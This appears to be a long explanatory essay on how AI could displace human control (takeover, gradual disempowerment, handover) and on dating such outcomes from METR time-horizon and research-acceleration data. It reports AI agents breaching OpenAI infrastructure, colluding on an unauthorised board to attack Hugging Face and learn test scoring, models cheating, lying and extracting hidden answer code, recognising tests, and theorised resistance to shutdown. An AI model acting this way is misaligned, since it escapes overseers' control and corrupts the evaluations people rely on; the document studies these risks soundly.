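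No one has shown an AI system surviving for long against people determined to stop it. In the Zero Energy test, nobody was trying to remove the intruder, and the runs lasted hours or days. The July incidents are more informative because they were real. On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and shut down the service it used for training, which it later restored under tighter restrictions. The agents had got further than the company intended, but staff could still turn the service off. One company regaining control of its own computers is weak evidence about whether people could stop an AI system with copies in many countries or with human allies, and there has been no public test of either case.

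These two gaps count most against a near-term takeover in which machines fight humanity and then carry on without it, and less against other forms of machine succession. People who had deliberately handed over authority might go on maintaining the machines, as Butler expected, and would have no wish to switch them off. Assessing those forms would require evidence from governments and companies about who can overrule an AI system's decisions and how often anyone does. The tests of 2026 measured only what a system can do when someone gives it a task.

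AISI plans to give the next version of Zero Energy better isolation and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. This should show more clearly how a model gets in. To learn whether it could stay, testers would also need defenders who know it is there and spend weeks trying to remove it.

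## How capable machines could come to replace human control

Machine succession could happen through takeover, gradual disempowerment or handover. Some steps on each route have already happened on a small scale, while others are still conjecture.

### Takeover

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, argue for takeover in its strongest form:

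1. Developers grow AI systems instead of designing them. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's output scores well, and nobody fully understands the result.
2. Many different aims can produce the behaviour that training rewards, so a system will probably end up with aims that its makers did not intend.
3. More computers, energy and money help with almost any aim, and so does preventing people from switching the system off. A capable system would therefore gather resources and resist correction.
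4. A superintelligence would win the resulting conflict, and everyone would die because it would put the world's matter and energy to other uses.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who liked energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners that taste good but contain almost no energy. Similarly, a system trained to be helpful might come to pursue something that only coincided with helpfulness during training.

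El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, agree that nobody fully understands these systems. They attribute this to the complexity of neural networks and deny that it proves a model has its own strategy. They are right, because a system that nobody understands could have dangerous aims, harmless ones, or none that last beyond the task. Evidence of unintended aims therefore has to come from how models behave.

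That evidence has grown since the book came out. Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, argues that current training produces models that aim for high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. Christiano co-invented the method of training AI on human feedback that made ChatGPT possible, and he led safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026. He adds that penalizing models for cheating sometimes makes them cheat more cleverly. The cheating has been observed, but it is an inference that a model pursues its score as a goal in itself and would keep pursuing it after the test. A takeover would require a lasting goal of this kind.

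In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. This modest aim was enough for them to cooperate and take over computers, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict.

Christiano thinks the attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable system to see humans that way and to seek a complete takeover, because people who can switch it off could stop it from achieving nearly any goal it might have. Nobody has observed a system doing this outside a test.

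| Step | Observed by December 2026 | Still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended aims | Models cheat for high scores, sometimes more cleverly after penalties | A system keeps one aim across many tasks and over months or years |
| Gaining resources | Agents cooperated without permission and took over the computers running their evaluation | Agents build up money, computers and human allies for later use |
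| Resisting correction | Agents got further than OpenAI intended, but staff shut down the affected service | Agents keep running after governments and companies try to stop them |
| Winning | No comparable event | Agents defeat organised human opposition for good |

A takeover could come from many AI systems acting together rather than from a single superintelligence. Christiano describes billions of agents that think much faster than people, and a large group of them that might try to overthrow a government. He thinks they might have advantages in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. Of these, hacking has by far the strongest public evidence. Overthrowing one government would fall well short of machine succession, because other governments would still have their own armies, power stations and AI systems.

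### Intelligence and power

The sceptics' best objection applies to the last row of the table. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society, but they reject the common view of it as something like a separate species. They also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. People today are far more powerful than people were ten thousand years ago, although their brains are much the same, because they have better knowledge, tools and institutions. AI adds to those tools, so a hostile AI system would face people who have AI systems of their own.

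Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to try a system in minor roles before trusting it with important ones. A system that misread its instructions badly enough to endanger the world would have failed at smaller tasks first, so organisations would not give it a more important role.

This argument works well against a clumsy machine, but less well against a system that can tell when people are testing it, which could behave well until it had an important role. Models increasingly recognise tests. The agents in July also took access that nobody had given them, so power over computers does not always depend on a promotion. They did not keep that access, though, and controlling a company's servers for a while is very different from controlling the company, whose staff can call the police, cut the power and buy new machines.

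The psychologist Steven Pinker raises a related objection, that intelligence is not a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals to humans to superintelligence. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) that his argument rests only on the claims that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that models will at some point exceed human intelligence.

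Alexander answers the complaint about the word "intelligence" but not the point about experiments. A model that reasons perfectly about a new drug still has to wait for patients to take it. This limit matters less in a conflict, because a side only needs to know more than its opponents, who also have to wait for experiments.

People who seize control of countries usually already command soldiers, money or a party, and are rarely the cleverest people there. This suggests that position matters more than intelligence, which is reassuring as long as AI systems hold no such positions. But companies and governments have their own reasons to put AI systems in these positions, so human history does not settle whether capable machines could replace human control.

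### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how humans could lose control without any AI system plotting against them. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, through means such as voting, boycotts and strikes, but more because these systems have always needed people to do the work and the thinking. A state that starved all its citizens would have no soldiers or taxpayers. People can easily overlook this protection because no society has ever been without it.

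People influence the economy mainly as workers and consumers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output, and about 60% of output has gone to labour for over a century. Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because someone needs their work. If AI systems do that work better and more cheaply, people no longer get that money from wages.

Competition would push companies to hand decisions to machines even if their owners disliked it. A firm that insists on human review of every decision will lose business to one that does not. Companies can copy AI workers in minutes and owe no minimum wage or payroll tax on them. The process can start before the machines are ready, because young people who expect AI to take over a profession have less reason to spend years training for it. The resulting shortage of skilled people gives employers another reason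 to automate.

In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. Cheap machine work makes the tasks that still need people more valuable, but this effect ends once too few of those tasks are left. Rising pay in the early years of automation would therefore be weak evidence against the theory.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, through shares or state payments, but the economy increasingly serves ends other than theirs and they can no longer redirect it. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land and energy because AI systems outbid them. Relative disempowerment is enough for machine succession if it spreads to government and becomes permanent.

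The argument about culture relies on an analogy with evolution, in which ideas and customs compete to spread. Until now they have needed human minds to carry them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can now write, select and pass on ideas, so a harmful idea might keep spreading even if no human community survived to carry it.

A small real example began in early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody, sometimes hostile personality and called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.1. Sydney did little harm, and it spread mostly because people found it entertaining and shared it. The case shows that a pattern of behaviour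 can pass from one model to another through the public internet, but a culture that no longer needs a human audience is still conjecture.

States depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials. A soldier can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that alienates enough soldiers falls. Dean Ball, who heads the Strategic Futures team at OpenAI and previously advised the White House on AI, makes much the same argument in *These Parchment Barriers* (2026). He writes that political power has always rested on the cooperation of many people, and that autonomous weapons and tax revenue from data centres could remove the need for it. Kulveit and colleagues point to a partial precedent in states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them.

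In oil states, rulers have become more independent of their citizens, but the rulers are still human. Automating the police and the tax office could likewise leave a president or a small elite with enormous power. For that to become machine succession, these rulers would also have to lose control to the systems they rely on. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen as politicians come to depend on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, until the politicians decide very little themselves. This last step is much less certain than the weakening of ordinary citizens, because a dictator who wants to keep power has good reason to watch for it.

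### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons why a healthy part of society may fail to protect the rest. An example of such protection would be voters making the state tax AI companies and share out the money.

The economy, culture and the state influence one another in ways that can work for or against people. Governments regulate companies, but companies also lobby governments and advertise to voters, as the tobacco industry did for decades. As AI companies grow richer, they can use their wealth to weaken the rules that would limit them.

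A remedy can also shift the problem elsewhere. If most people live on state payments funded by AI profits, they regain purchasing power but become more dependent on a government that no longer needs their taxes and so has less reason to listen to them. Similarly, a state that regulates AI-made culture to protect its citizens gains power over what they read and believe.

Finally, the same incentives operate everywhere at once. Companies want lower costs, states want to keep up with rival states, and lonely people want someone to talk to. Together, their choices could disempower humanity even if none of them wants that.

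Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse. People who notice what is happening to them form parties, go on strike, pass laws and sometimes smash machines. Their beliefs about the future can also change it, as when a sound bank fails because its customers believe it will. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects the mere prospect of superintelligence to cause upheavals of this kind, possibly before the technology arrives. He calls such a break in society a "social singularity".

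Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but argue that those who resist the pressure to automate will eventually lose out to those who do not. This is convincing for a single company in a competitive market, but less so for a large country, which can impose the same rule on every company within its borders. Even then, a rival country may pull ahead. Jedlička is more convincing in doubting that the decline would be smooth and unopposed. But conflict does not guarantee that humans keep control, and it might lead a frightened government to automate its army faster.

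### Slow adoption

Gradual disempowerment also requires people to use AI for nearly everything, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to take decades. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, their early adoption, and the later adaptation of people and organisations. For example, a language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses it is a product. Each stage proceeds at its own speed. Factories, the classic precedent, took about forty years to benefit fully from electric power because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working around it.

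Figures from early 2026 fit this view. Deccan Herald's *AI adoption* (2026) reports that 38% of employees told Gallup in the last quarter of 2025 that their workplace had integrated AI, almost the same as in the previous quarter. In a large survey by the National Bureau of Economic Research, 80% of firms said AI had no effect on their productivity or employment. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the pace "surprisingly slow".

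AI companies are adopting AI much faster than the rest of the economy. Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026. These companies have expert users, few old systems to replace and a strong interest in their own product, so they are a poor guide to how quickly hospitals or town halls will adopt AI. Their use of AI still matters because they develop the next models. If AI speeds up that work, its abilities could improve rapidly while the rest of the economy has barely adapted to the previous version.

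Narayanan and Kapoor have continued to test their view against such developments. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes a June 2026 piece on why AI has not replaced software engineers and will not, and an August piece with early evidence that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. The record so far supports the August claim, since people at OpenAI still set the research priorities. The claim about engineers is hard to judge, as Anthropic's 90% figure shows, because writing code is only part of the job. Claude could write nearly all of the code while engineers still decided what to build. But engineers who do less of the work themselves depend more on the system's account of it.

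The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* criticises the reasoning behind this view. It grants that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but calls it a non sequitur to conclude that AI is like earlier technologies. The objection is sound, because the early years of a normal technology and an abnormal one could look the same. Slow adoption in 2025 is therefore weak evidence about a system that could do every job in a company, including reorganising it.

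Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) answered some critics in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* by explaining that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In their newest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) concede that advanced AI is transformative and want better evidence on whether it could improve itself. They still hold that the pace of social transformation depends more on human and organisational change than on AI capability. They contrast this view with what they call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will overcome all human and organisational obstacles.

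In 2026 AI proved famous theorems and broke into a hardened network, which supports the critics on capability. Figures from the start of the year, at least, support Narayanan and Kapoor on adoption in the wider economy. How much slow adoption matters to a forecast of succession depends on the route. It delays gradual disempowerment and gives people time to respond, but it does not stop the process, which has no deadline. It offers little protection against takeover, because agents can break into computers whose owners have not adopted them.

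### Handover

People might also see where competition was leading and accept it. In *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay on OpenAI's website that gives only his own views, Ball claims that many people in the AI industry privately expect this. He asks readers to imagine a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts, invest the money and run the factories, all better than people could even with AI's help. Human managers would only slow the company down, so its owners would have a strong incentive to hand control to the AI systems. If every company did the same, humans would lose their leading role in the world economy and, over time, in politics.

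Ball leaves open whether the machines would then look after people generously, a few humans would keep great wealth and power, or everyone would be disempowered together. He opposes the whole prospect. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* (2026), he argued in the Harvard lecture on which the essay is based that humans built civilisation and are therefore justified in continuing to direct it. The Salient's critic agrees with this aim but finds his positive vision thin.

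The company in Ball's example would also fit in a paper on gradual disempowerment, since competition drives the change in both. It counts as a handover because people understand the result and choose it, or at least stop opposing it. Teslo describes a more hopeful version, in which humanity entrusts its future to a benevolent AI and lives comfortably under its care. Her main example is an essay by Scott Alexander that sets out several forms of handover, including one he calls "God". If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, he would rather let it choose both its own direction and humanity's.

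Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such a system was benevolent, and when most of humanity would have agreed to its rule. The first question is harder, because no test under human control can fully show how a system would behave once nobody could correct it. A government could hand over authority gradually and keep the right to take it back. But machine succession would require giving up that right, and that final step would still be untested.

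So far, people have only talked about a handover. Some employees of AI companies expect one, and a few writers defend the idea. No government is known to have given an AI system authority that the government could not withdraw.

### The dispute of November 2026

The talk became a public dispute on 25 November 2026, when Axios reported a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should one day surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of a follow-up article, adds that an Anthropic slide from several years earlier described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

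Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied the same day that he held such a view. He compared rule by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. Even if that were true, he wrote, people should not give up self-determination to an autocrat or an AI for efficiency or security. He distinguished this from letting AI do specific tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He sees great benefits in that, but thinks limits may be necessary on AI systems that build their own successors.

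The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports two earlier remarks by Amodei alongside his denial. In February 2026 he said that in some safety-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In late 2024 he predicted that AI systems would be "the leaders" and would order humans and other AI systems around. Neither remark proves that he favours handover, because the first fits his distinction between tasks and government, and the second is a forecast rather than a wish.

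The line between tasks and government is sometimes hard to draw. Driving a car is clearly a task and ruling a country is clearly government, but drafting a law, setting a hospital's budget and choosing targets for an army fall somewhere in between. People can hand each of these to AI as a task that machines do better. If they handed over enough of them, elected politicians would keep their titles but lose most of their influence, without anyone having decided to hand over government.

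Other executives have opposed handing control to AI. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people "should not be okay" with it, and Altman said that promising a cure for cancer along with the loss of all agency is a terrible sales pitch. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without making their products any differently.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who opposes handover, thinks the whole industry lacks an alternative. In early December he wrote in his newsletter, thezvi, that "'Handover is not the plan' is not a plan", because strong forces would push towards handover even if people managed to build an aligned superintelligence. The next day he added that every alternative he knows of, apart from not building superintelligence, is either unstable or at least as bad as handover.

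Mowshowitz's best example is a proposal he praises from the computer scientist Boaz Barak. Barak wants people to use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others, so that misaligned systems always stay too weak to endanger the world. This works only if AI does not improve faster than the monitoring, and Mowshowitz notes that Barak has no good way to set or enforce such a limit. Another participant, an OpenAI employee who writes as roon, finds it easy to oppose handover in principle, but observes that in practice organisations have done well for decades by handing more and more of their operations to machines.

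The gap Mowshowitz has shown in the executives' statements does not make handover inevitable. Societies often manage for a long time without a plan for the final outcome, and a disaster or an election could still lead governments to stop superintelligence development. The executives' denials are some evidence against a deliberate handover, since the people best placed to arrange one now have to disown it in public. They are little evidence against gradual disempowerment, which would happen through competition regardless of what the executives prefer.

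### Chips, power and repair

On every route, somebody has to keep the machines running, and AI systems are still far from being able to do this without people. Such self-sufficiency requires everything the machines depend on to keep working. If 9% of the chips in the world's data centres failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still work after seven years. But a gas-fired power station stops when its fuel runs out, and a data centre without power or cooling stops too, even if its chips still work.

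A takeover that kills everyone is not possible until the machines can run this whole chain themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares's scenario therefore requires either a very large number of robots or some new technology that replaces the human supply chain. A superintelligence might invent such a technology, but both the superintelligence and the invention are conjecture.

Humans could nevertheless lose control much earlier. Many regimes have depended completely on the labour of people who had no say in them. Farm workers under a dictator could starve the capital if they all stopped work at once, but they rarely manage it, because each needs to eat and the police arrest the organisers. A company run by AI systems could hire technicians on ordinary contracts, and they might not know or care who made the decisions. In a handover, people would maintain the machines willingly.

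People also come to depend on the machines. Once hospitals, banks and food deliveries rely on AI systems, switching those systems off hurts people immediately, while a lack of spare parts may take months or years to affect the machines. Christiano devotes part of his lectures to why "just shut it down" is harder than it sounds. A government that shut the systems down would have to accept immediate deaths to remove a danger that many of its citizens might not believe in.

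Succession would be fragile if it happened while AI systems still needed human workers. A large enough strike, or an army that seized the power stations, could restore human authority. Whether such a succession counts as lasting depends on how likely people are to act together, and AI systems that run the news, the police and the payment system could make that very unlikely. The AI systems would also have a reason to build robots quickly, and companies might build the robots for them just to make money.

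Self-sufficiency matters even more for what happens to people afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues note that past regimes, however cruel, tended to collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs, because they depended on people. AI systems that still needed technicians, miners and electricians would have to keep at least those people fed and housed, but if the systems were self-sufficient, people's survival would depend on the systems' aims.

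## Turning capability trends into dated forecasts

Forecasters who want to put a date on machine succession usually choose a measure of AI capability, estimate how fast it has been growing and extend the trend into the future. Many use an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which estimated a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

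### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and asks them to work as fast as they can. For most tasks, the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR's staff check suspicious runs for cheating. The last step, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, is to fit a curve that predicts the agent's success from the human time:

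success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. For a task as long as the horizon, t/h is 1 and the formula gives 50%. The larger b is, the more sharply the success rate drops as tasks get longer than the horizon.

METR originally estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, could complete tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes with 50% success but only 27 minutes with 80% success, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Success reaches 80% where (t/h)^b equals 0.25, with t the task length, h the 50% horizon and b the slope, so these two figures imply a slope of about 0.58. This shallow curve gives the model a 71% chance on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on a 16-hour one. An employer who needs four jobs out of five done correctly should therefore plan around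 the 27-minute figure, which is less than a tenth of the 50% figure.

At 99% success, the same curve gives a horizon of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. The seven-second figure is best read as a sign that we can learn little from the curve about highly reliable work.

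The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can run by itself. When agents finish a task, they usually do so several times faster than people. "Half the time" is an average across tasks, so an agent's chance of success on any one task may be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

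### From 16 hours to a working year

METR's time-horizon estimate for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from March 2026, is 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about seven times to reach that length.

How long that takes depends on the doubling time, and estimates vary. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period since 2019. With its newest set of tasks, the figure was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The post *METR Time Horizons* puts the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, or 105 days.

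| Doubling time | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 105 days | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 7 months | March 2028 | April 2030 |

Assuming a doubling time of seven months instead of 105 days delays the working-year date by about two years. Uncertainty about the starting point matters less. At 105 days per doubling, starting from 8.5 hours instead of 55 delays the date by about nine months.

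The stricter standard of an 80% success rate matters more. If the slope stayed as shallow as it was for Claude Opus 4.5, reaching an 80% horizon of 2,000 hours would take another 3.4 doublings, or one more year at the fast pace and two more at the slow one. Growth might also slow. *METR Time Horizons* includes a case in which the doubling time returns to seven months by the end of 2026, which would put the working-year horizon around the middle of 2029.

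METR's first projection already looks too slow. In 2025, METR expected a horizon of one working month between late 2028 and early 2031, as Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) reported. Every row of the table gives an earlier date. The long-run trend fit the years it was based on, but growth since 2024 has been faster.

A 2,000-hour task also has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people or many copies of a model could divide them up. To check the forecast directly, METR would need tasks that take a skilled person a year, and someone would have to spend a year working on one.

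### Trouble with the measure

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are unrealistic. METR concedes much of this, and the gap between benchmarks and daily work at OpenAI and Google also supports the objection. Unrealistic tasks can still support a forecast, however. If AI's time horizon on real work were always 100 times shorter, it would reach any given length 6.6 doublings later, a delay of about two years at the fast pace and four at the slow one. But the lag may not be constant. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a date forecast for software does not apply to work in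 general. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* complained in 2025 that many readers had taken the study as confirmation that AI would replace most workers within five years.

METR is also running out of hard tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. It warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable, so the extrapolation starts at the edge of what METR can measure. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, though the models themselves had not changed. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. Over seven doublings, this revision alone brings the forecast date forward by eight months.

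Cheating has made the problem worse. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR obtained three very different horizons:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours;
- 71 hours if METR discards those attempts, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours;
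- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, so how cheating is handled can move a forecast by 16 months at the fast pace and by more than two and a half years at the slow one.

Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that better tasks would not solve the underlying problem, because AI capability has no proper scale like that of a thermometer, where each degree is the same amount of warming. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but few people would call them 50% better. Benchmarks can likewise rank models without measuring how far apart their capabilities are.

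Time horizons seem to avoid this difficulty because hours are real units, but Lewis questions whether capability grows in proportion to them. In a later version of METR's data, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this single update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty. If so, models that improved by the same amount each year would have horizons that doubled at regular intervals, and the steep curve would reflect how people work as much as how AI develops.

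This does little to weaken a forecast of the horizon itself, which is only a claim about future test results, but it does weaken the inference from exponential growth in the horizon to exponential growth in ability. Lewis also suspects that the faster growth since 2024 is partly an artefact, because models were then moving from METR's very short tasks to its longer ones, which may separate strong models from weak ones more sharply. If he is right, the faster doubling times in the table overstate the pace of progress.

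### When AI speeds up AI research

A straight extrapolation assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it at the same rate. Good's intelligence explosion requires progress to speed up because AI systems do the research. In some economic models, this acceleration compresses many years of progress into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*.

The effect compounds only if AI speeds up research by more than the problems get harder. Suppose each new generation of AI makes research 1.5 times as fast, but each generation takes 1.2 times as much research as the last because the easy ideas have gone. Each generation then takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, so the intervals are 12 months, 9.6 months and 7.7 months. If each generation instead needed twice as much research as the last, the intervals would be 12, 16 and 21 months, and progress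 would slow even though AI was doing more of the research every year.

Work that people do not delegate sets another limit. If AI does a share p of the work and does it s times faster, the speed-up of the whole is:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, that part takes 8% of the original time, while the remaining 20% takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 28% of the original time, making it about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than five times faster. At OpenAI, where agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, the share of work not delegated to AI is still large. Training runs also take weeks, however quickly someone writes the code for them.

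The formula also gives a reason to expect sudden change late in the process. If AI were infinitely fast, delegating the first half of the work would double the overall speed. Going from 80% to 90% delegated would also double it, from five to ten times the original speed, and going from 90% to 95% would double it again. Yet a company can become several times faster long before it automates everything. METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking this possibility.

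Measuring how much AI now speeds up research is difficult. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so in a July 2026 note METR's Thomas Kwa considered what this implied for research as a whole. Under standard economic assumptions, he concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of a researcher at Anthropic (Kwa, 2026). He gave this as his own opinion and noted that colleagues disagreed.

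The calculation assumes that each line of code is worth as much as it was before. A commenter on Kwa's note reported that a team with coding agents can test many more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. When code takes less effort to produce, people tend to write code they would once have skipped, so the figure of eight is a poor measure of useful research.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

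The best public evidence on acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training methods, staff surveys, and records of how much code people and agents wrote. They also held about 15 interviews, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics.

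METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, this index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI, but is very uncertain about this estimate, and it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

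Outsiders would have had trouble detecting this acceleration. Mowshowitz quotes the assessment at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) and notes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged growth. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. They also explain why METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published shortly before with its model Haiku 5.5.

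Staff gave far higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, people using the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. People gave them with little thought, and making employees more productive doesn't speed up the company by as much, because experiments still need computing power and time.

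METR found no sign of a bottleneck in ideas, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the visit, and METR has little confidence in this finding. The index might exaggerate progress, since it covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It might also understate future progress if agents take over more of the research.

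Lewis's objection also applies here. "Twice as fast" requires a point on the index to mean the same amount of progress in 2026 as in 2024. The statistical model behind the index relies on this assumption and cannot be used to prove it. Growth might still have accelerated if measured on a different scale, but not necessarily by a factor of two.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to achieve it. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the research.

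Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement to an unusual degree. They have some reason to. METR takes no payment from the companies, although it accepts access and free use of their models, and its team had not expected substantial acceleration. It also found that the public risk report its host, Anthropic, published in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Still, the assessment covers one company at one time, and a factor anywhere between 1.3 and 3 allows very different forecasts.

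### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, has published the best-known dated forecasts of research automation and revised them often enough to show what changes them. In its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and superintelligence follows by the end of that year. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, but that his median had already moved to 2028. Others on the team had later medians, some in the early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one, though many people took it as the group's central forecast.

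The later forecasts concern the arrival of two kinds of AI. An Automated Coder exists when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The table gives the dates by which Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland thought each had a 50% chance of arriving.

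| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | about 2030 |
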